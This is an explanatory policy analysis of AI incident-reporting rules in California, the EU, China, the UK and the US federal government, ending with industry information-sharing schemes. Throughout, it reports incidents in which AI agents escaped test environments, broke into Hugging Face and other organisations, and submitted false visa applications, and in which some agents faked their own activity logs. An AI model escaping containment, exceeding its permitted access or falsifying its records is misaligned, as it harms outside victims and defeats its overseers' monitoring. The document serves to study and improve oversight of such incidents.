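Arnold and Llerena think events like the Hugging Face breach may not need rapid reporting, because the company should be free to concentrate on repairs. This is only partly convincing, because other companies needed a quick warning about the software flaw that the agents had used. Arnold and Llerena's fallback, a simple notice followed by a fuller report, would work better here. The law would also need to require another notice when the danger grows, as happened when OpenAI learned about the other affected services.

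### California's executive order and the bills that followed

On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which directed California's Government Operations Agency and Office of Emergency Services to recommend changes to the state's AI laws by November 16. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), they were to work out how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including events like the recent hackings. Newsom also asked for recommendations on outside evaluations and on a "kill switch", which he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047.

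The order shows that the governor no longer thought SB 53's reporting rules were sufficient. About five weeks after Snow testified, it directed the Office of Emergency Services to work on widening a threshold that the office had just been defending. These positions are compatible, since the office could read the current law correctly and still think it should change.

The report California published in November recommends expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor's list of the main proposals gives more space to safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. It does not include a new deadline or a new definition of an incident.

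None of this changes what companies have to report, because that requires legislation. On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he planned another executive order the following week. The order would let agencies start preparing before the bills passed, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). A special legislative session would let the new laws take effect immediately. Newsom is about to leave office, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to call one. In November, Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, along with independent verification and the power to shut models down.

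California lawmakers introduced several AI bills on the first day of the new session in December. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) says they cover AI that improves itself, data protection for workers and consumers, and independent oversight of frontier developers, and that a draft federal law could override some of them. Newsweek doesn't list incident reporting among the topics, though one of the oversight bills could still include it. California will keep its current reporting threshold, which the Hugging Face breach did not meet, until a bill changing it passes.

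## What must AI companies report to the European Union and other governments?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European AI Office, although the breach fell below California's reporting threshold. It is unclear whether the EU's rules required the report. If they did, they would appear stronger than California's.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (roughly, frontier developers) to track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the report must also cover possible corrective measures, and in some cases a copy must go to national authorities.

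The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until August 2026. The Next Web reported that the maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

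### Why the definition of a serious incident fits badly

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a model set up for particular uses, such as screening job applicants. Lawmakers first wrote the Act for systems and added rules for models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. LawAI points out that lawmakers never adapted the definition of a serious incident, which still mentions only systems.

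The definition works reasonably well for a hospital's diagnostic tool, which has a known purpose and patients it might injure, but less well for a model that escapes from a test, when the main concern may be what the model could do next. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose models.

To count as serious, an incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. The Hugging Face breach does not clearly fit any of them:

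- **Death or serious harm to health.** Nobody was hurt.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law.
- **Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.** LawAI sees nothing serious enough in the public record.
- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** This is the only plausible category, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did no physical damage.

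The fundamental-rights category might be relevant if a breach exposed personal data. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that EU and UK law require organizations to report a personal data breach even when no human attacker was involved. But that report goes to a data-protection regulator, and in this case the duty would have fallen mainly on Hugging Face.

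The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems does not make the property category any easier to meet. The relevant factors are how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The agents copied four private code repositories, which presumably left the originals intact. Under a literal reading, the Act probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

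### How the Commission extends the duty to cyberattacks

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models partly fill this gap. They treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, which means copying them out of a secure environment. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act.

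A breach "related to the model" could mean only an attack on the model, but LawAI argues that it also covers attacks by the model, because the term "self-exfiltration" implies that the model can be the one acting. The Code supports this reading more clearly than that term does, because it lists cyber offenses by models as a risk that companies must address and requires a report if a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious breach.

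Neither text defines "serious" precisely. LawAI would consider that the agents got around the controls isolating them, that hundreds of them joined the attack, and that some faked their own records. Those facts show how badly OpenAI lost control. A company that looked instead at the victim's losses might conclude the same breach was minor.

The guidelines and the Code are also not binding. The guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the Act, and a court could disagree. The Code is voluntary, so a company can refuse to sign it and try to show compliance in another way.

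LawAI thinks a court should accept the wider interpretation, because the EU Court of Justice considers a law's purpose and context as well as its wording. The AI Office is supposed to learn from incident reports about serious risks that only the company can see, and a definition that left out most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. This is a good argument, but a company facing a large fine could reasonably reply that it had followed the definition lawmakers wrote.

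Signatories have good reason to follow both texts. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code.

### What the Code requires, and when

The Code sets the deadlines that the Act leaves out. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Next Web reports a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

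The table shows these deadlines for the Hugging Face breach, assuming the five days started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach.

| Report | Deadline under the Code | Date for the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 5 days | July 25 |
| Update | Every four weeks until resolution | August 22, if the incident was still open |
| Final report | 60 days after resolution | September 27, if OpenAI resolved the incident on July 29 by shutting down the last known model of the family |

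The first report would have been due ten days before California's deadline and two days after New York's. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI met the July 25 date.

The Code's reports must cover:

- the timeline and the chain of events
- the harm and who was affected
- the model's role
- corrective actions
- a root cause analysis.

This is far more than the date and "short and plain statement" that California requires. However, the list does not include indicators of compromise, so the reports may be more useful to a regulator than to a company searching its network for an intruder.

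Signatories must also check media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they may have missed, and give users and outsiders a way to report problems. They must keep their records for at least five years.

Of the rules in force during the 2026 incidents, the Code comes closest to a full baseline. It specifies a recipient, a deadline, minimum contents and a duty to update. But the Code is voluntary, and most of these details appear only there. The Act itself requires only that companies report "relevant information" about an incident without undue delay.

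### Models that companies use only internally

People disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company never intends to release, like the one that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

cep thinks it does not. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and cep reads the reporting duty as applying only to models already on the market. On that view, a company's unreleased models could escape from one test after another without the company owing the AI Office a report.

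LawAI considers the law less settled. It cites an argument that the Act's requirements apply throughout development if a company plans to sell the model in the EU, although regulators cannot enforce them until the model is released. Even if that argument is right, the requirements would not obviously cover a model that the company never planned to sell.

The Hugging Face breach may have been reportable anyway, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on July 9, the day after the agents escaped the test and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. The Act covers incidents to which an AI contributes indirectly, so it could apply even if Sol did not do most of the damage. LawAI argues that if Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, OpenAI also had to report what the internal model did, because a report that left out the main attacker would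 hardly contain the "relevant information".

It also would not matter that OpenAI was testing the models with reduced safeguards. The Act requires adversarial testing, so LawAI sees no reason to exempt what happens during a test.

This is LawAI's explanation of why OpenAI may have had to report, but OpenAI may have had other reasons to do so. If LawAI is right, the duty depended on OpenAI's release schedule. If OpenAI had released Sol on July 16, or had tested only the internal model, the legal case for a report would have been much weaker, even though the breach could have been just as bad for Hugging Face.

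LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by models count as reportable incidents, and to include near misses that reveal a material increase in risk. It also suggests requiring reports on purely internal models when a company could foresee a substantial impact in the EU, but doubts that the current Act covers this.

### What OpenAI did not report

OpenAI did not file a formal report on the attack on RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the attack by then and was in contact with the company.

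Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty narrowly, since it had reported its most serious known incident but not this one. Other explanations are also possible. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI believed this, it may have seen no serious breach to report. It may also not have known about the attack until outside researchers published their findings on September 11. If the Code's five-day period began then, it ended on September 16, two days before Euractiv's story.

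Evidence also conflicts on whether the hijacking of the German website was reported. Reuters said the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report on it, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. Both outlets seem to have relied on the same Commission warning that reports are not "just a tick-box", so one may have misunderstood which incident the Commission was discussing.

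If Reuters was right, OpenAI reported an incident in which nobody had shown any measurable harm. That would be a fairly broad interpretation of the duty, and would make it harder to argue that OpenAI filed no RubyGems report because it interpreted the duty narrowly. That explanation is more convincing if Euractiv was right. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian health portal.

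The AI Office can also ask companies for more information. In October 2026 it sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and to Anthropic about the three outside organizations its models had compromised. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

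These powers could make up for a first report that lacks detail, but as with the reporting duty, it is unclear whether they cover models that escape from testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this question about the Act, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers disagreed about it.

### Sharing reports with other countries

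Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only where necessary and only with countries that have agreed to protect the information.

LawAI points out that European regulators could use this power to share incident information with their US counterparts. For example, American officials might learn details of the Hugging Face breach that no state law required OpenAI to give them. However, European regulators do not have to share anything, so an American agency cannot count on receiving a report, or on receiving it in time to warn anyone.

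### How China, the United Kingdom and other countries compare

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Their rules deal with quite different problems.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content promptly, retrain or adjust the model if necessary, and tell the authorities about the incident and any misuse by users. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments in a "timely" manner. The Future of Life Institute notes that the 2023 measures are not directly tied to catastrophic or frontier risks. A provider whose service produced an illegal deepfake would have to report it, but neither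 set of rules clearly covers an agent that breaks into another company during a test.

Some Chinese companies may have gone further on their own. Z.ai, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at government agencies for risks such as biological and cyber threats. This is Z.ai's own description, but agreeing on contacts before an incident is a useful part of a baseline for sharing information.

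The United Kingdom had no comparable reporting requirement specific to AI in July 2025. Its data-protection law would still require a report if an agent exposed personal data, but not if the agent stole only source code.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, compared incident reporting in 24 countries, including China and the UK, as of August 31, 2026. The World Internet Conference published the assessment in Beijing, with contributors from Chinese technology companies as well as foreign universities. It placed countries in five tiers, using public evidence:

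| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, arrangements for passing information on, and published records of how officials handled specific incidents. It must also cover near misses or have responded officially to incidents in public databases |
| A | An official channel, a legal duty and published records |
| B | A channel, a duty or arrangements for passing information on. Published records and official responses together also qualify |
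| C | Published records or official responses |
| D | Less than this |

Only about a quarter of the countries reached Tier S or A, compared with about two-thirds for monitoring AI risks. Fewer than 30% reached those tiers for sharing risk information and holding joint exercises across borders, which suggests that few countries could rely on a foreign government to warn them.

Qiao and colleagues do not rank countries overall, but their criteria give some idea of where each one stands on reporting. China should be in at least Tier B because of its legal duty, and so should France, Germany and Italy, because the assessment counts EU law for them. The UK's data-protection duty does not count, because it does not specifically address AI. The UK could reach Tier B with, for example, an AI-specific reporting channel or sharing arrangement.

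The assessment may underrate countries that handle reports confidentially, since Tier A requires published records. It may also overrate countries with weak rules, because the criteria do not consider how soon a company must report or what the report must include. A law that requires as little as California's could satisfy the requirement for a legal duty.

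## What has the US federal government asked AI companies to report?

In January 2025, the US federal government published voluntary checklists for AI companies to use in reporting security incidents. In October 2026, a White House task force told companies that reporting was an obligation, though Congress had not passed a law requiring it. Some members of Congress have proposed such a law, which would also replace state laws on incident reporting.

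### CISA's voluntary playbook

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook days before the Biden administration ended. The playbook explained how companies could report threats to AI systems and exchange details about them. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*.

The playbook has two checklists, one for an ongoing attack and one for a newly discovered vulnerability. It also has directions for less clear-cut situations, such as suspicious behavior or a newly published report about an attacker. CISA meant it for the analysts and engineers who handle incidents.

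Separate checklists for attacks and vulnerabilities make sense because someone has to warn the victims of an attack, while the software's maker has to fix a vulnerability, preferably before attackers hear about it. OpenAI's notice to JFrog on July 6, 2026 was a vulnerability report. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also told CISA that its agents had used the flaw to take over a server.

CISA based much of the playbook on two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which about 150 people talked through imaginary incidents. Microsoft hosted the first in Northern Virginia. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, hosted the second, about an AI incident in the financial sector, in San Francisco. Eric Wenger of Cisco told Axios that the exercises let companies look officials "in the eye" and understand how the officials would use the information. This trust matters because companies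 that don't trust the agency can choose not to report.

Trust between individuals can also disappear when they leave. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, and other top officials were about to leave, and Republican leaders in the Senate had called for abolishing the agency. Easterly pointed out that most of the agency's 3,400 employees would stay. Scale AI's head of security said the company would keep sharing information even if the program ended, but an agency can't assume that every company would do the same.

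The playbook was also mainly about attacks on AI systems. It does not seem to have been written with a developer's own agents in mind, although a company could have used the incident checklist for them. Anthropic contributed to the playbook ten months before it published its report on GTG-1002, but readers cannot tell from that report whether the company used either checklist.

### The White House framework and the accord

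The Trump administration also began with voluntary measures. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident-response practices, as Raunak and Cihon noted in their slides. The plan led to the May 2026 workshop at NIST, which more than 400 people attended. NIST now plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order also directed agencies to create a clearinghouse for sharing information on vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A clearinghouse like this could share details of the flaw in JFrog's software without disclosing that an AI model had broken into a company.

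The White House then wrote a framework for overseeing the most powerful models before their release. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that the final text had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The framework might still have had a process for confidential reports.

Few people could check the framework's text. The White House showed it to selected companies in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, but did not let them scan or photograph it. Those companies were essentially relying on memory, but engineers responding to an incident need written instructions. One source told Axios that the government's definition of a frontier model amounted to assuming that companies would know when they were making one.

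On September 29, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

On December 3, the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company keeps good logs and reports what it finds, but an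 audit doesn't replace telling an agency about an attack while it is happening.

### The demand of October 2026

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications its model had submitted, one in May and 19 in August. The next day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

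Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael lead the task force. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

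The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This began a 120-day period, ending around February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

Michael's assignment was to build a system through which companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.) This would cover far more than the state laws, which require nothing for most jailbreaks. It would also have to settle several practical questions that the October demand did not:

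- Which jailbreaks matter? Users try to get around safeguards constantly, so a duty to report every success would produce a huge number of reports.
- When does the time limit start? Hoefer describes a duty to disclose "immediately", which could mean from detection or from the company's decision that it had an incident.
- What should the first notice contain, and who is on duty to read it?

The demand also has a weak legal basis. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. But Michael vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, if companies did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Restricting a company's foreign sales could cost it far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million. However, a company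 might doubt that the government would take such a drastic step over a late report of a minor incident.

By November, the task force had begun to favor incentives and was urging agencies to limit penalties for companies that report security incidents, according to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

It is too early to say whether the demand has worked. Anthropic reported the visa applications voluntarily, before the task force issued its statement. The case also shows the limits of voluntary reporting, since the department heard about the first application roughly five months after the model submitted it.

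The government can also quickly dissolve a body that has no statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to investigate major cybersecurity incidents, had no statute and no power to demand evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a major breach of telecom companies. A later administration could drop the Super Intelligence Force's reporting demand just as easily.

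### What the October guidance recommends

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) the day after the task force's first meeting. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called it the most detailed federal guidance on securing the closed environments where companies test models.

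The ten practices fall into five stages. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026, before the guidance existed, shows why each stage matters.

| Stage | Recommended practices | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls and get staff ready | Agents shared tools and credentials through an internal server |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs |
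| Respond | Keep and analyze evidence, and shut down unwanted activity | On-call staff let the test continue after an alarm on June 27 |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents | OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, share information publicly | OpenAI published its account but did not name the US agencies it had told |

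NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting agents to a list of approved network addresses, restricting communication between agents to intended channels, and building ways to shut agents down quickly. They advise companies to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They also recommend running drills, including drills for reporting, and deciding in advance how to score an incident's severity.

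On evidence, Hoefer notes that the guidance asks companies to reconstruct what agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and write a report afterwards. These steps would fill much of the gap LaRoche found in the state laws, but no law requires companies to follow the guidance.

The guidance also provides channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about control incidents and near misses. Hoefer points out that a series of near misses can show which safeguards keep almost failing. However, NIST's AI center, CAISSI, may be less independent than a company expects. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

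Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is a fair concern, since a voluntary practice gives a victim no right to hear from the developer. Under the guidance, however, companies should coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to the companies. Such a channel could help a victim that suspects a particular company, but it would not have helped RubyGems, which did not know whose agents were attacking it.

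### How a control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident

An AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. The table applies the definitions used by NIST, NSA and CISA to some actual and possible events.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
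| An Anthropic model submits visa applications on a live website | Probably | Arguable |
| Spies use Claude to break into companies (GTG-1002) | No, because people directed it | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An agent makes payments that its operator did not authorize | Yes, if significant | Not necessarily |
| An agent moves a robot arm in a way its operator prohibited | Yes, if significant | Not necessarily |

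The visa applications are hard to classify. The State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems, but NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. If the website's rules prohibited automated or false applications, the event could fit both definitions.

A reporting system needs to cover both control incidents and intrusions. Companies would not have to report GTG-1002, in which people told the AI what to attack, if the system covered only control incidents. A system limited to intrusions would miss unauthorized payments and many other things that agents can do without hacking. Michael's planned system, which would cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, sounds broad enough to include both.

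The definition of a control incident also depends on the word "significant". NIST, NSA and CISA list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company has to decide what is significant. That is tolerable in voluntary guidance, but in a law it would give companies the same discretion that Arnold and Llerena criticized in California's test for catastrophic risk.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

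On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill contains the main oversight provisions of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from seven weeks earlier. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the draft.

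Axios reported in September that Congress had not passed a law on how companies should report AI incidents. Federal legislation that could override state AI laws was still a draft in December, according to Newsweek.

The bill would cover every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for larger companies.

| Tier | Yearly revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Duties |
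|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | $50 million | $1 billion | The above, plus a published safety framework, registration and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large (about five companies) | $5 billion | $10 billion | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

A startup with no revenue would therefore have to report incidents as soon as it trained a large enough model. This is sensible, because a model can escape from a company even if it has no customers.

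Like the state laws, the bill calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident", but it defines the term more broadly. A company would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, deception by a model to defeat its developer's controls, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. California's law requires companies to report these events only if they also involve death, injury or increased catastrophic risk.

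The Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control. If the 72 hours ran from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, the report would have been due on the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. An earlier report might have been due on July 8, three days after OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal server, depending on whether "loss of control" includes an escape that stays inside the company. It would help if the sponsors defined the term.

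If every escape from a test environment is reportable, companies will have a stronger reason to prevent escapes. But a fall in reports would be hard to interpret, because models might have stopped trying to escape or might have learned to do it when nobody was watching.

The bill is weaker on what a report must contain. A company would have to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. California requires all of this and a short description. Federal officials could require more through regulations but would not have to, and until they did, a company could report on time without naming the victim.

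Under the bill, reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could not subpoena documents to get more information, would not have to pass reports on and would have no dedicated funding. Employees could report incidents confidentially, but the bill omits an earlier draft's whistleblower protections.

The Secretary of Commerce's one strong power would be to suspend or restrict a model, including one that a company uses only internally. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. But the secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the department would probably learn about the problem in time but have little power to act.

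### Should a federal law replace the state laws?

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect minors, enforce their general laws, set rules for their own purchases of AI and regulate companies that deploy AI.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Trump argued that companies needed one place to go for approval: "They can’t go to California, New York and various other places." The order was meant to block state regulation through lawsuits and funding cuts, but it could not repeal a state law by itself.

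Trump's argument applies better to approvals than to incident reports, because a company that files a report doesn't have to wait for permission. Filing three short reports also costs little for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Multiple reporting requirements are a more serious problem during an emergency, when the same few people may have to deal with several deadlines and definitions while trying to stop an attack.

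Better reasons for a single federal report are that it would produce comparable data and give the information to a national government that can work with CISA, the FBI and foreign allies. The federal definition would also cover incidents that all three states currently miss. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, a company in California would have to report more kinds of incidents, and report them sooner, than it does now.

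But preemption would also stop states from improving their reporting requirements. New York's AI office can write detailed rules about what reports must contain, and California is considering a broader reporting duty. A weak federal list of required contents could replace both. Congress could avoid this by setting a federal minimum and letting states ask for more, though some differences between state requirements would remain. It could also accept one shared form that satisfies every jurisdiction, but governments would have to agree on the form.

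The FRONTIER Act also lacks a severability clause, which would say what happens to the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it. A court might strike down the federal transparency duties, for example because they compel companies to speak, but leave the preemption in place. Companies might then have neither a federal duty nor a state one. The sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties.

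Preemption would therefore be reasonable if it replaced the three narrow state laws with one federal law that had a broader trigger, required useful information in reports and was backed by an agency with the means to act. The current bill offers only the broader trigger and, compared with California's law, a faster deadline.

### Were the failures just faulty test environments?

A skeptic could argue that the recent incidents were ordinary faults in test environments and don't justify a special reporting law. Considerable evidence supports the first claim. OpenAI's agents used a flaw in common software, and the company's staff continued a test after an alarm. Anthropic's models reached the internet from a partner's test environment, and the UK AI Security Institute had left internet access on. Much of the federal guidance is familiar security advice, such as giving a system only the access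 it needs.

A faulty test environment may explain how the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them coordinated an attack or why some faked their logs. NIST, NSA and CISA say that agents create new problems because they act on their own and are good at hacking. A security gap that would have been harmless with older software can give an agent a way into another company's systems.

Even if the faults were ordinary, that would not be a reason for companies to keep them to themselves. Hugging Face needed the same warning whether the cause was a new form of AI behavior or a badly configured network. Ordinary faults are also more likely to exist at several companies, so a report from one can help the others.

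If most escapes come from poor containment, lawmakers have another reason to base the reporting trigger on observable events, such as a model reaching a blocked network, rather than on tests of deception or catastrophic risk.

The argument also counts against requiring a full investigation of every escape. If a model reaches a public website through a misconfigured setting and does nothing there, a brief entry in a periodic report should be enough. If it breaks into another organization's systems, that organization and an agency need to know quickly.

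Lawmakers could instead use existing cybersecurity reporting channels for AI incidents. This would suit the Hugging Face breach, which was a cybersecurity incident for the victim. It would be less reliable for the visa applications or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, in which a model used a public form as a person would. Existing channels could handle those cases only if lawmakers added unauthorized actions by AI agents to the events that companies report.

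## Which body should receive the information and pass it on?

An agreement on reporting has to name a recipient, and the recipient has to know who else needs the information. California, New York and Illinois each require companies to report to state offices, but the victim of an incident may be in another state or another country. Industry groups, security agencies and regulators could all take on a wider role in receiving reports and passing them on.

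A good recipient can also connect reports from different sources. For example, someone who knew about both the junk packages on RubyGems in May 2026 and the OpenAI agents' unauthorized internet access later that month might have linked them long before outside researchers did.

Experts in AI security consider this kind of sharing important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) drew on interviews with industry leaders, officials and other specialists, followed by a workshop to refine the results. The more than 20 contributors ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. They ranked it sixth in cost-effectiveness, with playbooks for responding to incidents third.

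The participants came from industry, government and civil society and were not a random sample, so the ranking reflects the informed opinion of a small group. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclosed that some of the recommendations could bring the company business, but information-sharing was not among their examples. A high ranking also doesn't settle who should run the system.

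### What the largest AI companies share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum's six member companies already exchange some information under their agreement of March 2025. It covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities and other flaws**, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to frontier models or manipulate them. Members can share indicators and information about who is responsible.
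- **Capabilities of concern**, which are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as hacking, acting autonomously or helping to develop biological weapons.

The Hugging Face breach doesn't fit neatly into the threats category, because the agents attacked a company's servers rather than an AI model. OpenAI could still have shared what it learned about the agents' hacking ability as a capability of concern.

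According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with helping companies make their models more secure, but doesn't describe a particular attack that the exchange helped stop. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and cybersecurity.

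Forum members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and planning for incidents. This makes it safer for a company to tell its competitors about a weakness. However, the Forum's list of nine permitted uses does not expressly include warning an outside victim or passing information to a government agency. The Forum has not announced any deadlines.

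The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies first, and to build channels with governments "as needed". For now, the agreement lets six companies learn from each other. A small organization like RubyGems would benefit only if a member contacted it separately.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, a broader group of companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed something closer to a baseline. It published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which members would report incidents involving AI agents. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects and is hosting the discussion, lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

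Members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorization or breaches confidential information. They would also have to report when a system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorized, as described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Unlike California's deception test, these criteria rely on observable events. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a model's belief that it was in a simulation would not be an excuse.

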